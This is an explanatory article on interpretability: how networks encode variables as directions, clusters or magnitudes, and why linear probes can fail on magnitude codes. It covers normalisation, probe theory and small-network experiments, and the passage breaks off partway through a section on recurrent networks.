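# How neural networks encode variables, and why linear probes can miss what is stored in magnitude

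## Categories, directions and magnitudes as ways to encode a variable

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation vector, a list with one number per unit of the layer, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). If a network must use some property to perform its task, such as the brightness of an image or the position of a word, its activation vectors have to contain information about that property. Such a property is a variable, and the rule that connects its values to activation vectors is a code.

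When a variable changes, the vector that encodes it may jump from one cluster of vectors to another (a category), shift along some direction, or grow or shrink, in whole or in part (a magnitude). The difference matters because the most common tools in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) look for directions and can miss a variable stored in a magnitude.

### Activation vectors, length and normalisation

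An activation vector with d numbers is an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. The arrow's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing every entry by the length gives the arrow's direction. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and (6, 8) has the same direction and twice the length. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the codes differ.

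Researchers usually think of an activation vector as a sum of parts. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that stands for one feature (some property of the input, such as a mention of dogs) and $a_i$ is the amount of that feature. Each term $a_i v_i$ is a component of x, and $a_i$ is its scale. If most of the $a_i$ are zero and the $v_i$ are nearly at right angles to one another, the inner product of x with $v_i$ (multiply matching entries and add up the products) gives back roughly $a_i$. There may be more features than dimensions, a situation that researchers call superposition.

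In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, the vector of most interest is each token's residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its output to it, so later layers can use the outputs of earlier ones. A few 2026 models depart from this single running sum. GLM-5.3-Flash has a residual path with four streams, according to *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026). In Kimi K3, a deep layer can use the outputs of all earlier layers directly, according to the newsletter erogol.

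Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size before the next computation reads it. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) gives the form that practitioners use:

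$$\mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2+\varepsilon},\qquad y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

The $\gamma_i$ are learned scales, one per entry, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. If every $\gamma_i$ is 1 and ε is ignored, the input (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and gives an output of about (0.85, 1.13). The input (6, 8) has twice the root mean square, so it gives the same output. Zhang and Sennrich show that, in general, rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged, and all outputs lie on a sphere of radius √d. The learned scales stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the ellipsoid's shape depends only on γ. LayerNorm does much the same, but it first subtracts the mean of the entries.

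The computation right after RMSNorm therefore has no access to the vector's length. If the normalisation layer rescales only the copy that the next module reads, the residual stream keeps the original length. That length still has an effect there, because the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding (1, 0) to (0, 2) turns it by about 27 degrees, while adding it to (0, 20) turns that vector by only about 3. According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025), GPT and most later models normalise before the attention and feed-forward modules, Gemma 3 normalises both before and after them, and OLMo 2 normalises only after them. The modules in OLMo 2 therefore receive the stream with its length intact, although a further RMSNorm inside attention rescales the queries and keys.

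### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from activation vectors. It multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. The sum is the estimate, unless the variable is yes-or-no, in which case the probe compares the sum with a threshold. In an early demonstration in 2016, Alain and Bengio trained such classifiers on vision networks and found that features like the presence of a cat or a dog became easier to extract in deeper layers (described in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*). A probe's weights define one direction, and two vectors with the same projection on that direction get the same estimate, however much they differ otherwise. For some magnitude codes, this means a linear probe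 must fail.

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose the variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. As *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it, an encoder maps the input to a list of values that are mostly zero, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the quantity that training minimises, summed over many activation vectors, as

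$$\lVert x-D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_0$$

E and D are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term counts the nonzero values, and λ sets the weight of this term. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count, which has no useful gradient. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions. Each entry of the sparse list is a latent, and it has an activation value on every input.

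A standard SAE latent cannot go below zero because of the ReLU, so the SAE has to split an axis such as male versus female into two latents, as *AbsTopK* (2025) points out. The encoder also uses an inner product, so a latent's value grows with the length of x as well as with how closely x matches the latent's direction. *Size Doesn't Matter* attributes wasted dictionary entries to this dependence on length.

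### Directional, categorical and magnitude codes

In a directional code, a variable can be read by projecting the activation vector onto a fixed direction, which means taking the inner product of the two. For example, a network might encode the number of people in a photo along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The vectors (−1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3) then stand for one, two and three people, because those are their projections (for the first, −0.6 + 1.6 = 1). The count is not read from the vector's length, so (−1, 2) and (2, 1) stand for different counts even though they are equally long. Moving the vector at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) does not change the count, so the network can use that movement to encode another variable.

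In a categorical code, the values of a variable occupy separate clusters of activation vectors, and the points between clusters have no meaning. Suppose a network that sorts pictures of animals has clusters centred on (4, 0) for cats, (−2, 3) for dogs and (−2, −3) for horses. The nearest centre identifies the animal, so (3.9, 0.2) and (4.1, −0.1) both mean cat, and the small difference between them has nothing to do with species. The point (1, 1.5) is halfway between the cat and dog centres but does not represent an animal halfway between the two. Engels and colleagues suggest dog breed as a natural candidate for this kind of code. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report an actual case in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*. They applied SAEs to a network that reconstructs 3D shapes, ran it on 53,000 models from the Objaverse dataset, and observed discrete features where one might have expected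 continuous ones.

A linear probe can distinguish clusters. In the animal example, checking whether the horizontal entry exceeds 1 picks out the cats. The code is categorical because the positions between clusters mean nothing, but a probe trained only on examples from the clusters can't show this. Chris Olah proposes a better kind of evidence in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a continuous representation of the days.

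A magnitude code stores a variable in a size, such as the length of a vector, regardless of sign or direction. For example, a network might give familiar names long vectors and unfamiliar names short ones. Then (3, 4), (−5, 0) and (0, −5) all have length 5 and mean "familiar", while (0.6, 0.8), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have length 1 and mean "unfamiliar". Direction doesn't distinguish the two meanings, because (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) point the same way.

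### Four sizes that can carry a variable

The familiar-names example uses the length of the whole vector. A network can also use the size of only part of the vector, and the choice affects which tools and later computations can detect the variable.

A network can encode a variable as distance from zero along an axis, which is the absolute value of the projection onto that axis. For example, if the horizontal axis encodes how extreme something is, (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both mean "extreme", and (0.2, 1) and (−0.1, 1) both mean "ordinary". An axis with male at one end and female at the other is a directional code instead, because the sign distinguishes the two values.

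The scale of a component can show an item's position in a sequence. Suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first token's vector by 1 and the second's by 0.1 before adding them. "A B" becomes (1, 0.1), "B A" becomes (0.1, 1), and "A A" becomes (1.1, 0). Subtracting the larger piece of "A B", (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.1). Each piece's direction identifies the token, and its scale gives the position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code of this sort in small recurrent networks, which carry a single state vector from token to token. They called it an onion representation because reading it means peeling off one layer at a time.

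The ratio of two components can also encode order, regardless of absolute scale. With the same vectors for A and B, suppose (2, 1) means "A before B" and (1, 2) means "B before A". Then (4, 2) means the same as (2, 1), whereas in the onion code doubling the vector would put both tokens at the wrong scale. *Order by Scale* presents evidence for a ratio code in a small attention-only transformer and contrasts it with the absolute scales in recurrent networks.

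Ratio codes compare two sizes, but the ratio depends only on the direction of the whole vector, so RMSNorm preserves it, apart from a constant factor that the learned scales may introduce. A linear probe can tell which size is larger by checking whether the horizontal entry minus the vertical one is positive, but the ratio itself is not a linear function of the vector.

RMSNorm affects the other codes less uniformly. It removes the length of the whole vector, so distance from zero and the scale of a component survive only relative to the rest of the vector. For example, (3, 1) and (0.2, 1) remain different after normalisation because the horizontal entry can still be compared with the vertical one, but (3, 0) and (0.2, 0) become identical. RMSNorm can also distort directional codes. In the photo example, the projections 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.63, 1.26 and 1.34, because the vector for three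 people was longer than the others and RMSNorm shrank it more.

### Confusions between the codes

A variable whose value grows along a fixed direction has a directional code, even though the projection onto that direction gets bigger. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden order (A < B, B < C) and found that the vectors for the items collapsed onto a line. An item's rank is then its position on the line, which a projection can read. Flipping a vector's sign distinguishes a directional code from a magnitude code, because the projection changes sign while a length or a distance from zero stays the same. If the network uses only one ray from the origin, however, projection and length give the same values. For (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4), both give 1, 2 and 3,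 so no analysis of those vectors alone can show which one the network uses.

"Magnitude" can also mean how large a number is, so "numerical value" is a safer term for that sense here. A network need not represent 9,000 with a longer vector than 7. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text so that it can break the line in time. The counts lie along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. In their account, the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the projection into the subspace gives its confidence in that estimate rather than the size of the count.

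The term "categorical" can be confusing because neuroscientists also apply it to neurons. Categorical selectivity means that neurons fall into distinct groups of specialised units, with each group responding to one variable. In mixed selectivity, single neurons respond to several variables at once, in combinations that form no distinct groups. Neither kind of selectivity has much to do with whether a variable's values form clusters. Suppose brightness b and speed s vary smoothly. Two units that produce (b, s) are specialised, but their activation vectors form no clusters. Two units that produce (b + s, b − s) carry the same information in mixed form, and a large population with many different blends would show no distinct groups of neurons. In the animal example, the vectors do form clusters, even though both units help to tell the animals apart.

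### The linear representation hypothesis

Much work on language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally describes it as the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in some space. If the hypothesis holds, a linear probe can read a concept from a model's activations, and adding a vector to them can change the model's behaviour.

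Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features linearly, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features linearly. Csordás and colleagues grant that there is ample evidence for linear codes and direct their counterexample at the strong version. One solid magnitude code is enough to refute a claim about all features, but it doesn't refute the weak version. Their counterexample also comes from a small recurrent network, so it doesn't show how common such codes are in large language models.

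Garg and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each weight. The vector used to read a feature can differ from the vector used to write it. If a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) recovers the amount of "cat" exactly, because its inner product with "cat" is 1 and with "happy" is 0. If at most k features are active at a time, the number of dimensions a network needs grows roughly with k when the readout may be non-linear, and roughly with k² when it must be linear. A network could therefore store every feature as a direction even though linear probes cannot recover the weights.

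An influential 2022 definition of "linear" held that each feature has its own direction and that a network adds up these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Olah argued in 2024 that this conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense, and that the second was more fundamental. Mathematical linearity means that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A one-dimensional feature is then a ray from zero (or from a shifted starting point) whose meaning stays the same as its intensity varies, and a multidimensional feature is a family of such rays. Olah was not confident that this definition would last. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that an intensity direction appears as the circle's radius,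 so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

In this picture, size gives the amount of a feature. In a magnitude code, size instead determines which value a variable has. In the two-token example, making a token's component ten times smaller moves the token from first position to second, rather than making the token less strongly present.

| Code | Example in two dimensions | Operation that reads it |
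|---|---|---|
| Directional | (−1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3) for 1, 2, 3 | Project on a fixed direction, here (0.6, 0.8) |
| Categorical | Clusters around (4, 0), (−2, 3), (−2, −3) | Find the nearest cluster centre |
| Magnitude: whole-vector length | (3, 4) and (−5, 0) against (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) | Take the square root of the sum of squared entries |
| Magnitude: distance from zero along an axis | (3, 1) and (−3, 1) against (0.2, 1) | Project on the axis and drop the sign |
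| Magnitude: scale of a component | (1, 0.1) for "A B", (0.1, 1) for "B A" | Identify the largest component, subtract it, repeat on the remainder |
| Magnitude: ratio of two components | (2, 1) and (4, 2) against (1, 2) | Measure both components and divide one by the other |

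## When a linear probe must fail, and when its success misleads

A linear probe measures a projection of the activation vector, not its magnitude. A trained probe may still detect a variable stored in magnitude, because some projection may happen to grow with that magnitude. A theorem from 2023 gives the exact condition under which training a linear probe finds nothing.

### Equal class means

Researchers train a probe by minimising a loss, which measures how far the probe's outputs are from the right answers. The usual losses (cross-entropy for classification, squared error for regression) are convex, which means that the loss of an average output is never greater than the average loss of the individual outputs. The baseline is a constant predictor, which gives the same output for every activation vector. If 30% of the inputs are dogs, the best constant output under cross-entropy is a probability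 of 0.3 for "dog".

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all classes have the same mean activation vector, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss. They also proved the converse. The class means are equal exactly when every entry of the activation vector has zero covariance with the class label. They needed this result for concept erasure, which removes a concept from a network's activations. Their method, LEACE, makes the class means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

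One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over the class is at least the loss of that average output. If all classes share the mean μ, a constant predictor that always gives the linear predictor's output at μ therefore does at least as well on every class.

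For the other half, take a yes-or-no variable z that is 1 for a fraction p of inputs, and start from the best constant predictor under cross-entropy. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the probe's weights is

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means. If they differ, a small step of the weights along $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, so a trained probe beats the constant. The result extends to continuous variables if the loss is squared error, and the condition is then zero covariance between the variable and every entry.

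The condition doesn't limit how much information the vectors carry. If x and −x are equally common within each class, every class mean is zero, even if the vector lengths in different classes never overlap.

### Two classes that differ only in size

Suppose a network represents each name as an activation vector with d entries, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance of 1 for unfamiliar names and 4 for familiar names. The two groups are equally common. Both class means are zero, so a logistic probe trained on unlimited data gives every name a 0.5 probability of being familiar. With limited data, the sample means differ by chance, and the probe fits a difference that won't hold for new names.

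The squared length averages d for unfamiliar names and 4d for familiar ones. The best possible classifier compares how probable a vector is under each class:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}=\frac{3}{8}\lVert x\rVert^2-d\log 2$$

The rule labels a name familiar when the squared length of its vector exceeds about 1.85 times d, the number of dimensions. In one dimension the rule is right about 66% of the time, because many familiar names land near zero by chance. In ten dimensions it is right about 93% of the time, because the squared length combines evidence from ten entries.

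The theorem is about the loss that training minimises, so some thresholds can still do better than chance. Suppose we classify a name as familiar when its first entry exceeds 1.36. About 25% of familiar names pass this test and only 9% of unfamiliar ones do, so the rule is correct about 58% of the time. Training doesn't find this rule because a linear score that rises for large positive entries must fall for large negative ones, and familiar names are equally common at both extremes.

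| Classifier | Accuracy, 1 dimension | Accuracy, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 50% | 50% |
| Best threshold on any one direction | 58% | 58% |
| Threshold on squared length | 66% | 93% |

Researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, and 0.5 means chance. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear score's AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. For example, if class A always scores 0 and class B scores −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, both have mean 0, but B ranks below A in two-thirds of pairs. In the example with names, every projection has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because of the symmetry around zero, so AUROC would not detect even the 58% rule.

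### When a linear probe picks up a size

The probe in the example fails because the vectors are centred on zero. Suppose instead that the first entry has mean 2 and variance 1 for unfamiliar names, and that the network doubles the whole vector for familiar ones. The first entry then averages 2 in one class and 4 in the other, and a threshold at about 3.24 classifies about 77% of names correctly. Subtracting the overall mean from every vector, a common step before probing, doesn't change this, because the class means still differ.

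The choice of data can have the same effect. In the original example, if a researcher keeps only names whose first entry is positive, that entry averages about 0.8 for unfamiliar names and 1.6 for familiar ones. A linear probe works on this subset even though it fails on the full set. He et al. found that real networks can also contain information that is detectable only within subgroups. For 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, they used LEACE to erase one attribute in each pair from the outputs of four vision models. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among photographs that shared a value of the other attribute.

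A later layer may also have computed the size of x. For example, the outputs of two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to the absolute value of x. A linear probe on those units can therefore reach the full 66% in the one-dimensional example, while a linear probe trained on x stays at 50%. The later layer only puts the information that x already held about the name into a form that a linear probe can use.

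Scaling every vector to length 1 can remove a magnitude code or expose it. In the example with names, the directions have the same distribution in both classes, so no probe can tell the classes apart after scaling. In a different code, (3, 1) and (−3, 1) mean "extreme", while (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) mean "ordinary". Both class means are (0, 1), so a trained linear probe learns nothing. After scaling, the vertical entry is about 0.32 for the extreme items and 0.98 for the ordinary ones, and a linear probe separates them perfectly. The vertical entry was 1 for every item before scaling, but dividing by the length shrinks it more when the horizontal entry is large.

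RMSNorm has the same two effects, apart from its learned scales. When a variable is stored in magnitude, a linear probe can therefore succeed on the raw residual stream and fail on the normalised copy, or the reverse. The result on the normalised copy is the better indication of what the next module can use.

### Quadratic and MLP probes

A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of entries to the weighted sum:

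$$x^\top A x+b^\top x+c$$

If the matrix A is the identity, the first term is the squared length. If A is $vv^\top$ for a unit vector v, the first term is the squared distance from zero along v, which is the quantity to test in a classifier that keeps two variables on one axis. According to *WAQS* (2026), the best boundary between two normally distributed classes needs quadratic terms whenever their covariance matrices differ, and a linear probe suffices when they are equal.

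An MLP probe is a small neural network with at least one layer of nonlinear units between the activation vector and the estimate. Two ReLU units are enough to compute a number's distance from zero, and more units can approximate a vector's length. But MLP probes also fail on the onion codes of small recurrent networks.

Nonlinear probes find information in real activations that linear ones miss. LEACE leaves differences in variance between the classes, and according to *MANCE* (2026), a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept from them. The paper's method therefore adds a second step, used in all 119 settings of the study, that removes the two directions in which the class variances differ most. This is evidence that differences in variance are common, but it doesn't show that the networks use them.

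Some erasure methods create the information that a nonlinear probe then finds. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that edits that depend on the true label can do this. Suppose an entry is always 0 or 1, with mean 0.3 in class A and 0.7 in class B. Subtracting each class's own mean leaves −0.3 or 0.7 in class A and −0.7 or 0.3 in class B. The means are now equal, but a nonlinear probe can identify the class with certainty, which was impossible before. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes the same danger for methods that match the classes' covariances. Its remedy is to apply the same transformation to all data points, but this removes only part of what a quadratic probe can read.

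A strong probe may also compute the variable itself. If a network encodes an object's width and height along two directions, a quadratic probe can multiply them and output the area, whether or not the network ever represents area. A quadratic probe can also memorise its training examples because it has so many weights. On a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, it has about 8.4 million, while a linear probe has 4,097 including the constant.

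Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how well a probe can score by memorising words. A researcher assigns each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The network can't have learned the labels, so a high score must come from the probe's ability to memorise. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. When testing for a magnitude code, the researcher can also prevent much of this memorisation by giving the probe only the length of the activation vector.

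### Directions too crowded to read

A linear probe can fail on a directional code as well, because linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a network needs for each kind of readout. Suppose there are m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them are nonzero at a time, and every estimate must be within ε of the true value. A classical result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, covers readouts of any kind:

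$$d=O\!\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions suffice. The recovery method searches for the list of feature values that fits the activation vector and has the smallest sum of absolute values, and no linear probe can carry out this search. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues proved that

$$d=O_\epsilon\!\left(k^2\log m\right)\ \text{suffices and}\quad d=\Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right)\ \text{is necessary}$$

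The symbols O and Ω omit constant factors, which here depend on ε. The lower bound requires the total number of features, m, to be greater than $5k^3/\epsilon^2$. m matters much less than k, because going from a million features to a trillion only doubles log m.

The cost comes from interference. Let $a_j$ be the vector that writes feature j and $b_i$ the probe that reads feature i. The estimate of feature i is then

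$$\hat z_i=\sum_j z_j\langle b_i,a_j\rangle$$

and every active feature other than i adds an error. If each of these inner products is below ε/k, then k active features can't push the estimate off by more than ε. Random directions achieve this in roughly k² log m dimensions. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues use a theorem about the rank of matrices to show that, if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that there are many such pairs. Some probe must therefore receive interference of the same sign from k features at once, and an input that activates those features makes its estimate wrong by more than ε. A threshold on the probe's output doesn't avoid the problem, since the lower bound also holds for linear classification of yes-or-no features.

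A failed linear probe therefore does not establish a magnitude code, because the variable may be absent or its direction may suffer from too much interference. However, these bounds concern the worst case over all sparse inputs, while a trained probe minimises average error. If feature i varies independently of the others, its covariance with the activation vector is its variance times $a_i$. This is not zero, so by the equal-means theorem a trained linear probe does better than a constant. A linear probe that performs poorly but still beats a constant suggests interference, while one that does no better than a constant suggests a magnitude code if a length probe succeeds.

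### Linearly readable XORs

The XOR (exclusive or) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If a network encodes each feature as −1 or 1 on its own axis, the XOR is true at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and false at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so a trained linear probe learns nothing from these two axes, although a line that separates one point from the rest can classify three of the four correctly. On the diagonal through (1, 1), the true points project to zero and the false points project far from zero on either side. Two features encoded as directions therefore also contain their XOR, as distance from zero along this diagonal, even if the network doesn't use it.

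Linear probes can still read the XOR of two features in language models. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about cities, half of them negated, with either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. One probe had to detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This combination has no obvious use in predicting text, but the probe was almost perfectly accurate on activation vectors from layer 14. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75% accuracy that a single cut can achieve. The effect therefore depends on something that training produced.

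A network can make an XOR linearly readable as a side effect of computing other features. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the XOR of a and b equals a + b − 2(a AND b). If any direction tracks whether both features are true, a linear probe can combine it with the directions for a and b to read the XOR. Marks thought it most likely that the model computes many useful features that correlate with such ANDs, and that the probe adds up their signals.

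Theoretical work suggests that a network can compute many ANDs with relatively few neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of features, if few features are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks on the same task, explains how a layer can do this with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Since most features are inactive on any given input, the network can use the same weights for unrelated pairs. Neither result shows that LLaMA-2-13B works this way.

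These XOR directions could also make a probe for a simpler feature fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data in which b is always false. The XOR of a and b then always equals a, so the probe learns to rely on both directions. When b is true, the XOR is the opposite of a. If the two directions vary equally strongly, they cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to chance. Probes usually generalize better than this, which would make sense if XOR directions were weaker. In Marks's data, the simple features appeared in the first and third principal components, which are ordered by variance, and the XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. This fits the explanation that XOR directions are weaker.

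### Accurate probes on random networks

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) examines the more general problem that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A wide layer with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum approximates almost any smooth variable, just as a sum of enough waves approximates almost any curve. A random layer applied to a magnitude code can therefore make the length linearly readable.

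Kutluozen and colleagues compare a random network with what they call a linear world model, in which the activation vector is a linear function of the chosen variables plus a small remainder. In a linear world model, the variables account for most of the variance of the activations. In a random network, a probe may find the variables in a small part of the variance while the rest is unrelated to them. They propose three tests to distinguish the two cases.

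Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards. Instead of predicting the variables z from the activations f(x), it predicts the activations from the variables:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-Wz(x)-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and constant. The result is the share of the activations' variance that the variables explain linearly. This share can't exceed the share captured by the first r principal components, where r is the number of independent variables, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report it as a fraction of that limit.

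Spectral concentration measures whether the leading principal components are linear functions of the variables. It is calculated by rescaling the first r components to equal variance and averaging the share of each one's variance that the variables explain. The third test, transfer, requires a probe trained on one kind of image to work on another kind with the same underlying variables.

The first test case was a simulation in which two known variables passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small ReLU network. When the network had random weights and about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. Reverse predictivity, however, was around 0.2 for wide random networks and close to 1 for networks trained to report the variables with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A trained network with 1,024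 units scored 0.99 on this measure with weight decay and 0.78 without it, although the linear probe was perfect in both cases. How a network is trained can therefore change how it stores a variable without affecting probe accuracy.

The main experiments used SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with people and animals in two visual styles, and asked whether vision models encode their positions. DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained without labels, came out between the two extremes:

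| Test on SVG-World | Pretrained DINOv3-B/16 | Same network, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward probe, R² | 0.88 | 0.33 (0.66 on average with a tuned penalty) |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Fraction of the ceiling (one style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation of probe with position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of probe with position, new style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The forward probe alone understates the effect of pretraining, since models with random weights also score fairly well. But even in the pretrained model, positions explain less than a fifth of the variance. All six transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues tested had higher reverse predictivity than their random versions. Within the DINOv3 family, forward R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest model to 0.914 in the largest, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A probe can therefore score higher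 even when the variables explain a smaller share of the representation's total variance.

Results on other datasets were less consistent. On CelebA, pretrained models reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling and random networks reached 0.07 to 0.11. On two sets of artificial images, dSprites and MPI3D, pretrained models had better forward probes but lower reverse predictivity than random networks. The random networks represented these simple images in very few dimensions, so the variables could easily explain much of the variance. For two of six combinations of model and dataset, the result also depended on how the researchers wrote the variables as numbers.

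A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but the network may still encode them. Variables encoded along weak directions or along a curve get low scores. The tests also can't detect a magnitude code that a linear probe has missed. If the covariance between the variable and the activations is zero, the best matrix W is zero and reverse predictivity is exactly 0.

### Whether transformers must use linear codes

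Linear probes might still be preferable to other probes if transformers had to store variables linearly. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture forces them to. Transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the matrices an attention head uses to copy content from one token to another, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. By their theorem, any feature decoded through such a map lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts.

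In the proof, a linear map reads a feature with the vector w. Two contexts with the same value of the feature must then have the same projection on w, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. But the theorem applies only to "communicable" features, which by definition a linear interface can recover. It therefore shows that features with a linear readout have a linear form, and leaves open whether a network has other features.

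A code based on distance from zero falls outside the definition. A linear map sends x and −x to opposite outputs, so if both vectors mean "extreme", no linear readout can give them the same nonzero output. A code based on the length of the whole vector has the same problem whenever opposite vectors of equal length can occur. Transformers can still use such codes because they also contain nonlinear operations. Two neurons in a feed-forward module can compute an absolute value, and an attention score multiplies one activation vector by another. Saurez and colleagues note that their result may not cover features used in attention scores to determine where attention goes.

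In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the unembedding with an MLP, which made the readout nonlinear. In some runs, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, as in earlier work with linear readouts, and the linear probe succeeded. A network with a nonlinear readout can therefore learn a code that linear probes miss, but it doesn't always do so.

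Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues trace linear codes to training instead. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they use a simplified model of language to show that the next-token objective and the natural tendencies of gradient descent together promote linear representations. This could explain why linear codes are common even where nothing requires them, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

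The architectural argument is strongest at the output. The unembedding scores each token with an inner product, so a network that stores a variable as a distance from zero must convert it into a direction before the variable can consistently raise a token's score. Earlier layers don't need this conversion if a nonlinear module reads the variable.

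## Small networks trained on tasks with known variables

Magnitude codes are possible in theory, but only experiments can show whether training produces them. Small networks are useful for testing this because a researcher who designs the task knows which variables the network has to represent. If a probe misses a variable that the network clearly uses, the probe is at fault. In a language model, a probe may also fail because the model never represented the variable.

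### Repeating a list from memory

Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens in order. The network reads between one and nine tokens, each drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then a special token that marks the end of the list, after which it must output the list. It can store the list only in a single state vector, which has between 48 and 1,024 entries depending on the network. The task has one variable for each position, and its value is the token in that position.

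The network receives each token it outputs as its next input, and this feedback turned out to matter a great deal.

The networks were GRUs (gated recurrent units), which update their state with every token:

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot u_t$$

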